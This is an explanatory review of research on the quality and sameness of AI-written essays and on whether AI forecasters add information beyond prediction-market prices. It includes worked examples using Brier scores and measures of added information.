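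Invented details pass the swap test because a blockade that never happened is as specific as a real one. So it also helps to count the checkable claims per 100 words and look some of them up. The second answer contains at least three checkable claims (the date of the election, the nine-day blockade and the lender's agreement), plus a forecast that will prove right or wrong. A reader could perhaps check the first answer's claim that the subsidy strains public finances, but that is true of almost any large subsidy.

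### What editors call "slop"

The most detailed attempt to measure poor generated writing is by Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*. "Slop" is a popular word for low-quality generated text, but it has no agreed definition. The researchers asked 19 people with expertise in writing, journalism, linguistics, language technology or philosophy to define it and list its characteristics. Eleven of them already knew the word in connection with AI. Nine answers mentioned irrelevance, seven mentioned factual errors, seven repetition and five a lack of substance. The researchers sorted the answers into seven categories:

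| Theme | Category | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Little substance for the length |
| | Relevance | Content that doesn't fit the task |
| Information quality | Factuality | Errors and invented facts |
| | Bias | A slanted view, or no viewpoint where the text needs one |
| Style | Structure | Repetition and stock patterns |
| | Coherence | Poor organisation or sentence structure |
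| | Tone | Unnatural, wordy or needlessly complex language |

Slop in this sense is broader than blandness, since a lively article full of false quotations would count. Density is the category of slop closest to blandness.

Three professional copy-editors then each read 71 news articles and 41 short answers to search queries. Journalists had written some of the articles, and models such as Claude and GPT-4o had written others. The editors first decided whether each text was slop overall, then highlighted the faulty passages and labelled them by category. To measure agreement, all three read the same 45 articles and ten answers.

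The editors hardly agreed on which texts were slop. The three pairs scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A second measure, which allows for the label being fairly rare, gave 0.07 to 0.21. The editors agreed much better on where the faults were. In the articles, 64% to 80% of the passages that one editor highlighted overlapped with another's. By the second measure, they also agreed fairly well on whether a text had problems with facts (0.75) or density (0.55), but less on relevance and tone (0.24 each). A copy with the faults marked is therefore more useful than one reader's verdict that an essay is slop, which is weak evidence.

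All seven categories helped predict the overall verdict, and relevance, density and tone were the strongest predictors. For news articles, the significant predictors were coherence, tone, density, relevance and bias, while for short answers they were factual and structural faults. Analytical essays are more like the news articles, so a lack of substance probably counts heavily against them. However, the editors gave their verdicts before highlighting anything, so some may have looked harder for faults in texts they had already called slop.

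The study also shows a weakness in counting checkable claims. One passage described how Roman physicians treated gladiators' facial injuries and performed basic skin grafts. It was specific and checkable, but all three editors marked it as irrelevant. A count should therefore include only claims that bear on the question.

Standard automatic measures of text were poor at telling slop from acceptable writing. The best used only features of sentence structure and scored 0.64 or 0.68, depending on the statistical method. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen slop text gets a higher slop rating than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

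Shaib and colleagues also gave the editors' guide to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini. The models labelled only 3% to 8% of the texts as slop, while the editors labelled about a third, and the models' agreement with the editors was close to zero. No judge could have matched all the editors, since they barely agreed with one another. But GPT-5 also did badly at the easier task of finding the faults. When it looked for one category at a time, it found faults in 80% of the articles, close to the editors' 82%, yet its highlights covered on average only 3% of the text the editors had marked.

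Longer policy writing can have some of the same faults. Language models wrote most of the policy report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Human reviewers found that the drafts sometimes repeated points across sections, used terms inconsistently and made claims without adequate support.

### Why AI detectors don't measure quality

AI detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a text, which is a separate question from whether the text is good. Even a perfect detector would flag an excellent analysis if a model had written it, and would pass an empty press release written by a civil servant. Origin also appears to be much easier to detect than poor quality. Shaib and colleagues cite detectors that score 0.95 on the same scale on which their own best measure of slop scored 0.68.

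A model can also rewrite an essay to avoid the usual signs of AI authorship without adding any facts. The essay might then pass a detector and still be just as bland. If generated essays are blander on average, a detector's result would be weak evidence of quality, and it would be most misleading for the best generated essays.

### Blind comparisons with experts

Law professors preferred AI answers to their peers' answers when they didn't know the source, which suggests that AI legal analysis isn't obviously generic. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 American professors of contract law wrote short answers to questions that students might ask in office hours. Two of Google's systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same 40 questions. The professors then judged 2,918 anonymous pairs of answers, choosing from each pair the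 one they would rather give to a student.

When judges compared an AI answer with a professor's, they chose the AI answer about 75% of the time. The rate was similar for factual questions, hypothetical cases and policy questions. The professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers. The judges tended to prefer longer answers, but length, tone and other measurable features of style explained only part of their preference for the AI answers.

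The result is strong for this kind of writing, but a typical answer may be the best one for a first-year student, who usually needs a clear, standard explanation. An analytical essay, however, should contain something the reader couldn't find in a textbook. The professors may also have put less work into these short answers than they would into a published article.

Reviewers can sometimes tell that AI wrote a text even when the author's name is hidden, so their opinion of AI may influence their scores. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four expert reviewers read research proposals without being told which came from AI. They correctly identified 79% of the AI-written proposals and 72% of the human ones. The two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, made no mistakes.

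Yale Daily News' *Readers can’t accurately distinguish between AI and human essays, researchers find* (2024) describes an earlier blind review of 34 essays, 12 of them by AI. Readers identified the author correctly only half the time, and usually rated the AI essays higher for composition and structure. But they were less likely to rank an essay among the best if they believed AI had written it. This may reflect prejudice against AI, or readers may have guessed "AI" because they already disliked the essay.

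Preferences also depend on the reader. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared literary passages by expert writers and by models. When the models worked only from a prompt, readers with a master's degree in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages. General readers with a college education favoured the AI's writing, but they hardly agreed with one another. Models trained on copyrighted books did better, and the paper's main finding is that readers preferred their output to the expert writers'.

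Researchers often use a model as the judge because experts are expensive, and this can work reasonably well. In a small test in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 compared only ten pairs of AI-generated research reports and agreed with individual human experts 68% of the time. The experts agreed with one another 58% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports less encouraging results from a test of three leading systems on more than 750 psychology essays. The AI gave the same degree class as human markers only about half the time and often misjudged the best and worst work. This makes AI marking a poor way to find out whether models write excellent essays.

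### Sameness across many texts

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, showed that texts can improve individually while becoming more alike. They had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning about any use of AI.

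Stories by writers with access to five AI-generated ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than unaided stories and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which meant suitability for the audience and for publication. The most creative writers gained little from using the model. Stories in both AI groups were also more similar to one another than the unaided stories were, by about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among the unaided stories.

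The following year, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) published *Artificial Hivemind*, a much larger study of what models write by themselves. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, collected 50 responses to each request from each model, and reported 25 models in detail. To measure similarity, they converted each response into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0.

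In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's 50 responses to the same request was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with pairwise averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen gave the same self-help motto word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison, using pairs of the same models' responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8.

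Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request in a similar form. Some sameness remains, because response pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 similarity two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. But neither study has a human baseline. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses included a river. People might often choose a river too, since it is one of the oldest human metaphors for time.

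### Models and invited writers on the same questions

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers to debate questions with those of human writers. The questions came from debates in The New York Times and Boston Review, in which several invited writers answered the same question. Kim and colleagues gave five leading models 195 questions from the Times and 61 from Boston Review. Another model extracted the arguments and judged which ones overlapped. On a sample of 100 pairs, it agreed with each of two human readers 93% of the time about whether the overlap was substantial.

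| Measure | Human writers | Models given only the question |
|---|---|---|
| Unique main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Unique main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Unique supporting points among essays with the same main argument, New York Times | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Essays taking a strong side in yes-or-no debates, New York Times | 76.1% | 63.4% |

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument. Others wrote about religious purification, cultural differences in hygiene or the futility of trying to control life in the suburbs.

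The design probably exaggerates the difference in main arguments. Editors usually invite people they expect to disagree, so these writers probably vary more than a random group of experts would. Kim and colleagues also reduced each model's essays on a question to one representative argument, which left out any variety among those essays.

These problems matter less for the supporting points, because that comparison is between individual essays that share a main argument. In a further test, the researchers gave the models each human writer's main argument, tone and an anonymous biography. When the same model wrote on behalf of different people, 18.4% of its supporting points were unique, still less than half the human figure. This comparison covers only 16 of the debates.

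The supporting points also give some evidence of blandness. Human writers more often named a particular case, such as inadequate flood protection before Hurricane Sandy, or a concrete remedy, such as bicycle lanes physically separated from traffic. Models more often used phrases such as "research indicates" or recommended abstract reforms. This part of the study compares examples qualitatively, so it doesn't measure how much blander the models are. Kim and colleagues also didn't test whether the human arguments were better or more accurate.

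### Why models favour typical text

A language model picks each word partly at random, but common continuations have higher probabilities, so they come up more often. Many systems also exclude the least likely words. Jiang and colleagues used a common setting that keeps only the most likely words, whose probabilities together add up to 90%.

A generated essay is closer to the most common answer than to an average of what others have written, although people often call it an average. If about half of all essays blame a recession on interest rates and the rest blame oil prices, a model that favours typical text may give whichever explanation is slightly more common nearly every time, rather than blend the two.

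Training on human preferences could strengthen this tendency, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct and checked which response in each pair got the higher rating for helpfulness. Raters tended to favour the text that a base model, one without chatbot training, considered more likely. Zhang and colleagues express this as

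rating = true quality + α × log(probability under the base model).

The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. Raters may have had good reasons to prefer typical text, since it could also be clearer or more complete than less typical text that is equally correct.

Preference training rewards high ratings but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. If β is the strength of that penalty, and several answers are equally good, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to the power γ, where

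γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose the base model gives three equally good arguments probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If γ is 2, the probabilities become 66%, 24% and 11%. If γ is 5, they become 92%, 7% and 1%. A small preference for familiar text can therefore almost eliminate the other two arguments, even though no rater considered them worse in substance.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from one open model, Tulu, at different stages of training. Variety fell from 45% in the base model to 21% after the model had learned to imitate example answers, and to 11% after training on preferences, so a large part of the loss came before preference training. Some of the lost variety may have been useless, since a base model hasn't learned to follow instructions properly.

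Training models with automatic judges could make their essays even more alike. Kim and colleagues tested six such judges, including models that developers use to imitate human ratings during training. All six tended to score essays with common arguments above essays with unique ones, though for the judge trained on creative writing, the difference was clear only among essays written by models.

### Restoring variety

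A user can recover some of the variety by asking for it. When Kim and colleagues told the models to write a set of essays with arguments as different as possible, the share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini, compared with 65% for the human writers. But a typical model still produced only about half of the arguments the human writers had made. All five models together produced 98% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 68% of those that one person had made. Many of the models' additional arguments matched nothing in the human essays, and the study doesn't show whether they were insightful or odd.

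Changing the wording of the request has a similar but weaker effect. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance.

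*Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking a model for several responses in one prompt, with a probability for each. For a forecasting essay, one might ask for five explanations of a possible recession, each with a probability below 10%. In creative writing, the technique produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one response at a time. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 1.83 when the model wrote one joke at a time, 2.93 when it wrote a list and 3.01 when it added probabilities, so nearly all of the improvement for jokes came from asking for a list.

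*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. In its tests, the technique did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for many answers. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o's coverage of up to 50 answers was 90% with the plain request and 69% with the original *Verbalized Sampling* prompt.

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that changing the prompt or the random choice of words couldn't restore the variety of opinion in generated book reviews. This may conflict less than it seems to with evidence that prompts help. Prompts can clearly add variety, but in Kim and colleagues' results, models explicitly asked for it still missed many of the rarer human arguments.

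Giving models source material is a more promising remedy. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics and split the answers into 70 million claims. They grouped claims with the same meaning and calculated an effective number of distinct claims, which gives less weight to rare ones. This number averaged about 940 per topic when models worked from memory, and rose by about 660 when they were given passages from web pages.

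Newer models also produced more varied claims in most of the model families that Wright and colleagues tested. GPT-5 had the highest average, at 2,621 distinct claims, but a set of up to 40 web pages contained 3,110. Larger models produced less variety than smaller ones from the same period, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement. Some of the extra claims may be false, since these figures measure variety rather than accuracy.

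Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, still found that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a small standard selection. Newer models can therefore be more varied than their predecessors and still be narrow. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that answers can also be too varied for the task, depending on the model and the data. Further training on suitable examples can bring models with too little or too much variety closer to the right amount.

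People who write with AI may produce more varied ideas if they use more than one model. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), writers helped by one model produced more similar ideas than writers who worked alone, but writers helped by two models produced ideas as varied as those of the unaided group.

### Comparing sameness with experts

One can test for homogeneity by collecting several essays by a model and several by experts on the same question, with similar instructions and lengths, then counting how many of each essay's main points appear in no other essay in its group. This is safer than scoring the similarity of whole texts, because two essays with different ideas can score above 0.7 simply by answering the same question.

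The groups should also be the same size, since an argument has more chances to find a match in a larger group. If the sizes differ, a formula from Kim and colleagues corrects for it. Suppose a group has n essays, and d of the other essays share a particular essay's argument. In a random sample of m essays that includes this one, the chance that none of the others shares its argument is

C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1),

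where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the cleanliness debate, two of the nine writers made much the same argument, so n is 9 and d is 1 for each of them. In samples of five, each would appear unique 35/70, or 50%, of the time. If the other seven writers all made different arguments, the average for the group would be 89%.

Another approach is to count how many new ideas each additional essay adds. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. The human writers were applicants, not experts, but the method would work equally well for policy analysis.

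Researchers now have difficulty confirming that people wrote the essays they label as human. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to write responses for a small trial, but suspected that AI had written most of them and dropped the data. Essays from before ChatGPT's release avoid this problem, though models may have seen them in training. Kim and colleagues checked whether this affected their results by using six recent Boston Review forums, most of them too new for three of the five models to have seen. The human essays' main arguments were still more often unique (84%, compared with 36% for the models').

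The right comparison also depends on how people use the model. An expert who answered the same question on five different days would probably repeat the same argument, so a model that repeats itself isn't necessarily worse. But if thousands of people get their analysis from the same model, the fair comparison is with a group of experts, because those people would otherwise have read different authors.

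## Independent judgement or a copy of the consensus

A forecaster can be accurate without exercising any judgement. A model that repeats the prediction-market price on every question gets the same Brier score as the market, which is usually a good score. The Brier score only compares forecasts with outcomes, so it can't show whether the model copied the market.

Added information is the predictive value a forecast has beyond that of an existing consensus, such as a market price, a crowd forecast or the average of professional analysts. A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can still add information if they know something the traders don't.

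### Measuring added information

The measurement needs a set of resolved questions, with the price and the forecast for each. An analyst first finds the formula that best predicts the outcomes from the price alone:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price.

The analyst then fits a second formula that also includes the forecast:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price + c × log-odds of the forecast.

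Each formula assigns a probability to the actual outcome of each question. The average natural logarithm of these probabilities measures how well the formula fits. The increase in this average from the first formula to the second is the added information, measured in nats.

Here is an invented example with 200 questions. The market gives 80% to 100 events, of which 80 happen, and 20% to the other 100, of which 20 happen. A copier repeats these prices. An independent forecaster never sees them and relies on a separate source that is right three times out of four, so this forecaster always says 75% or 25%. The 100 events priced at 80% turn out as follows:

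| Independent forecaster says | Events | Happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 65 | 60 | 92% |
| 25% | 35 | 20 | 57% |

The market treats these 100 events alike, but the independent forecaster's answers split them into a group that nearly always happens and a group that happens a little over half the time. The events priced at 20% are the mirror image. The results for both forecasters are:

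| Forecaster | Brier score alone | Brier score of the formula with price and forecast | Added information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.188 | 0.132 | 0.085 nats |

The copier has the better Brier score but adds nothing to the consensus. The independent forecaster adds 0.085 nats, which means that the second formula gives about 9% more probability, on a geometric average, to what happened.

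Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) points out that subtracting each forecaster's Brier score from the market's leaves the ranking unchanged, because the market's score is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. In the example, the copier gets 0 and the independent forecaster gets −0.0275, so the copier still ranks first.

Small samples inflate the measure of added information, because even random numbers will usually improve the fit a little on the questions used for fitting. The improvement averages about 1/(2N) nats for N questions, which is 0.002 nats for 250 questions but 0.018 for 28, so an analyst has to subtract it. The measure also doesn't capture calibration. A forecaster who says 99% when 60% would be right can still add information, because the formula makes the forecasts less extreme. The measure should therefore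 accompany the Brier score rather than replace it.

### Price copying on ForecastBench

Entrants to ForecastBench's Tournament leaderboard see the price on questions from prediction platforms as it stood ten days before forecasts are due. Entrants to its Baseline leaderboard don't see the price and can't use search or other tools. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the best model on the Tournament's platform questions, ahead of several newer models. The Forecasting Research Institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

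Dominus calculated how much the price is worth. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without it, and Dominus compared their results in August 2026 with the score for simply submitting the price:

| Forecasts for platform questions | Index score |
|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 |
| The price shown, unchanged | 70.93 |
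| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the baseline models did little better than always answering 50%, which scores 50. With it, they improved greatly, but their changes to the price made their forecasts less accurate, on average, than the price itself.

The score for copying the consensus depends on the questions. It was about 81.5 in Murphy's sample of ForecastBench questions, so a system that scored 75 there would do worse than a copier. The same score would beat a copier in Dominus' data.

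Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, Dominus found that 442 scored significantly worse than the market. This comparison is slightly unfair to the entries because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the older price in the prompt. An entry could score significantly worse than the market just by copying the older price. The 70.93 line is a fairer standard, and 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard were at or below it.

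Only Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close to showing that they beat the newer price. Their p-values were 0.004 and 0.017, which aren't convincing after 527 tests. However, the Forecasting Research Institute and Good Judgment had already singled out these two, so there is a case for judging them separately. If Cassi's lead is real, copying can't explain it, because a system that copied the current price would only have tied with that price.

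Dominus also warns that a forecast can resemble the price without being copied from it. One anonymous entry among the top 30 came within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions. But about half of ForecastBench's platform questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where two well-informed forecasters would often independently give almost the same number. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, so nobody else can check what their systems saw.

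The superforecasters also saw the market price on all 90 of their platform questions. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." This forecaster may have thought the question through or accepted the price to save time, and the forecast would be the same either way.

Sometimes the system states what it based its forecast on. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market. In its rationale for the April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

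Forecasts can also be close to a consensus on average without following it case by case. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026), models forecast companies' earnings per share from their official filings. On average, the models' forecasts were near the middle of professional analysts' forecasts, but only 41% fell within the analysts' range. When the models saw the analysts' consensus, this rose to 60%, but their forecasts of reported earnings became less accurate. On ForecastBench, by contrast, seeing the consensus improved accuracy.

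### Two years of models against the price

The most direct measurement of added information comes from the June 2026 preprint by Vaticinus Research, a group that develops its own forecasting systems. The preprint names no individual authors. It covers about 371,000 forecasts of resolved platform questions, made by models from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 series in 25 rounds of ForecastBench from July 2024 to May 2026.

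After the small-sample correction, the models added about 0.001 nats beyond the price, which is practically nothing. Newer models did no better. Models released by mid-2024 averaged +0.0014 nats, and those released in 2026 averaged −0.0024. A negative figure means that the forecasts improved the fit less than random numbers typically would.

Showing models the market price didn't change this. In the July 2024 round, ForecastBench ran 46 model set-ups with and without it. With the price, forecasts moved towards it and the typical Brier score improved in every model family. But the information the forecasts added beyond the price was close to zero both without it (0.0008 nats) and with it (0.0028 nats). Moving towards the price therefore lost little useful independent information, because the forecasts contained hardly any to begin with.

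The 23 superforecasters in the preprint, who each answered at least 20 platform questions in July 2024, did far better on the same measure, adding about 0.09 nats on average. That is similar to the independent forecaster in the invented example. When Vaticinus Research restricted the models to the 56 questions that the superforecasters had answered, their lead over the models was 0.087 nats, with a confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.177.

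That interval is very wide, and it comes from a single round. The superforecasters may also have benefited from being compared with an old market price. The preprint appears to use the price from ten days before forecasts were due, so some of what the humans "added" may be news from those ten days, which the market had also absorbed by the due date. The preprint reports a Brier score of 0.131 for the market on these 56 questions. Dominus, who used the newer price on 57 questions from the same round, found 0.100. The superforecaster median scored 0.083, which still beat the newer price, but by a much smaller margin.

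The result for models is firmer because it covers many rounds and held when the analysts fitted the formula on half of the questions and tested it on the rest. However, it mostly concerns models answering from a standard prompt. Systems from outside teams, some of which search the web, averaged 0.004 nats, but this small advantage disappeared when the analysts removed the best round. Vaticinus Research hypothesizes that added information comes from research the market hasn't absorbed rather than from larger models.

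### What search adds

Bridgewater's experiments support that hypothesis. Alur and colleagues ran their system with and without search, and with and without the price, on the platform questions from ForecastBench's July 2024 round:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Model with the price, without search | 0.103 |
| Price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search, without the price | 0.085 |
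| Model with both | 0.075 |

Without search, the model was less accurate than the market price even when it was given the price, like ForecastBench's baseline models. It beat the price when it could search, without being given it. The researchers blocked the main prediction-market websites, so the model can't have copied the price directly, though news articles sometimes quote the odds.

The events had already happened when the system made these forecasts, so a search could return an article that revealed the answer. Alur and colleagues manually checked 502 search records and estimated that about 1.65% of results contained information from after the forecast date. Removing every suspicious result changed the score on the whole benchmark by only 0.0002. A bigger reason for caution is that there were only 76 platform questions.

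The system did less well against busier markets. Alur and colleagues built a second test from 322 markets on politics, economics and technology, and asked the system about each on five dates. The system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. The weighted average of the two that best fitted the outcomes put 33% of the weight on the system and 67% on the market. It scored 0.106, about 4% better than the market alone.

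A system that only copied the market couldn't have produced that improvement, so this one added information even though it was less accurate than the market. The confidence interval for its weight runs from 12% to 47%. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the five forecasts for each market share the same outcome.

On the 76 ForecastBench questions, by contrast, the AI received 87% of the weight, and mixing in the price made the forecast slightly worse. In a live test on 64 markets, where no article could reveal the outcome, the system scored 0.100 and the prices 0.111. That is encouraging, but 64 markets are too few to show that the system was better than the price.

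### When a weaker forecaster helps

A less accurate model can improve a forecast if it tends to disagree with the price in the right direction. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, express this with simple algebra. Let d be the model's forecast minus the price, and let e be the price minus the outcome (1 or 0). Let M be the average of d × e and A the average of d². Moving the price a fraction λ of the way towards the model changes its Brier score by

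2λM + λ²A.

The best fraction is −M/A, and it lowers the Brier score by M²/A. If the model's forecast tends to be below the price when the price is too high, and above it when the price is too low, M is negative and the price should move towards the forecast. If the disagreements are unrelated to the price's errors, M is zero and the model adds nothing, however large the disagreements are. If the model copies the price, its forecast always equals the price, so A and M are both zero.

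In the invented example, M is −0.04 and A is 0.1075. The best mix moves the price 37% of the way towards the independent forecaster's estimate, which improves the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.145. Combining the log-odds instead improves it further, to 0.132, because separate pieces of evidence can then reinforce each other.

Tiwari and colleagues tested four open models on 4,974 resolved questions, without giving them search, the price or any other outside forecast. The best model scored 0.095, compared with 0.076 for the outside forecast after a correction for calibration. Combining the outside forecast with the models' forecasts still improved its score by 3.35%. On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the gain was about as large but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

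Nearly all of the gain on markets came from Manifold, where people bet with play money. On Polymarket, the improvement was only 0.0004 and could have been due to chance. The models also deserved less weight where more people took part. Their combined weight was 20% in the quarter of questions with the least participation and 3% in the quarter with the most. This may explain why Vaticinus Research found almost nothing, though the two studies also combine the forecasts differently.

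A model's contribution fell by roughly half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007 Brier points, when it was shown the outside forecast first. Someone who wants a second opinion should therefore ask for the model's forecast before mentioning the price. A model that has seen the price may give a forecast that is more accurate but less useful to combine with the price.

How a model compares with the market also depends on how close the market is to closing. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five dates, without seeing prices. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 17% lower than the market's just after opening, but 83% higher just before closing. The late percentage is large partly because it is relative to the market's own error, which is small by then.

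The models also did best where the market was undecided. Claude disagreed with the market price by more than 20 points on 303 forecasts. It won 81% of these disagreements when the price was between 40% and 60%, but only 20% when the price was below 10% or above 90%. Lee and colleagues give no margins of error, and these groups contain only 68 and 81 forecasts. The pattern is still plausible, because there are usually good reasons for a price close to 0% or 100%.

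None of the ten models beat the market overall, and all of them lost to it on politics and finance. Search improved every model's overall score, but on politics GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without search and did much worse with it. Giving a model more to read therefore doesn't guarantee that it will add information.

*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) uses a more cautious method on markets where people bet on which words someone will say. The model starts from the market price and revises it using news and other text. The system then mixes the revised forecast with the original price. This mixture consistently beat the price alone.

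### Do models share the same mistakes?

Asking several models can seem like asking several experts, but if every model misreads the same poll, the average will misread it too.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation between pairs of models' errors (forecast minus outcome) was 0.77. Spiro cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise.

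A standard formula converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces it to the statistician Leslie Kish. For k forecasters with an average error correlation of ρ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 would count as about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro says 1.3), and a hundred such models would count as only 1.3.

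But this calculation exaggerates the problem for yes-or-no questions. Everyone's error is measured against the same outcome, so if an event happens, everyone who said less than 100% has a negative error. Two people who answer 50% to everything have perfectly correlated errors, even if they have never met. In the invented example, the market and the independent forecaster use separate evidence, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.69. The formula would count them as 1.2 forecasters, although combining them clearly improved the forecast. The human figures of 0.1 to 0.3 may also come from a different kind of estimate.

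The correlation between the sizes of the errors, ignoring their direction, is a better guide. In the example, it is zero. Lee and colleagues used this measure to compare models with the market and found correlations between 0.19 and 0.41. Some of this correlation would exist even between independent forecasters, because some questions are hard for everyone. The models and the market therefore often failed on different questions, so combining their forecasts could help. But no average of two models beat the market overall.

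Other evidence does suggest that models repeat one another. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that many leading models make highly correlated predictions on Metaculus questions. The best combinations used models that were accurate but different, and xAI's Grok 4 contributed more than its share because its predictions were less like the others'. But a model that differs from other models may still resemble the market. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a later version of Grok had errors closer to the market's than any other model did.

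Averaging repeated runs of the same model cancels random variation, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. In Alur and colleagues' tests on busy markets, the Brier score improved sharply between one run and five, but only modestly between five and 15.

Models may also agree because they have read the same articles. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) recommends dividing the documents among several copies of a model, so that each copy makes some errors of its own. Its mathematical argument assumes that each document contributes an independent error. But ten news stories based on the same press release could all contain the same error.

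### Weighting the models

If models share mistakes, an analyst might do better by learning how much weight to give each model. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested this with 15 models on Manifold questions, without search. The main test used 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. The plain average of the models' forecasts scored 0.313 (lower is better), much worse than answering 50% every time. Weights learned from earlier questions lowered the score to 0.241.

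The size of a model's weight correlated with the independence of its errors (0.48) but barely with its accuracy (−0.08). Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. Douven concludes that the benefit comes from the models' different patterns of error.

At least part of this has a simpler explanation. The plain average was badly overconfident, so pulling it towards 50% would have helped whichever models went into it. One of Douven's formulas uses only Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku, and scores 0.243. It applies the logistic function, which converts log-odds into a probability, to the difference between their forecasts. That difference is always between −1 and 1, so the result is between 27% and 73%. A formula that can't produce extreme forecasts was bound to do better than the overconfident average. It beat a constant 50%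 by only 0.007, so the models had little complementary knowledge, if any.

Markets did far better than the models in the same study. On a larger set of 208 questions, Douven compared the models' forecasts with market prices from August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended. The models' average scored 0.266 and the market 0.132, where lower is better. These models couldn't look anything up, so the comparison doesn't apply to a system like Bridgewater's.

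### Human errors in models, and the reverse

Models learn from human writing, so they could inherit human mistakes. Spiro compared the errors of the three models with those of the Metaculus crowd in five subject areas. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, their error patterns were similar, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology, for instance, both overestimated the probability of events by about 25 points on average.

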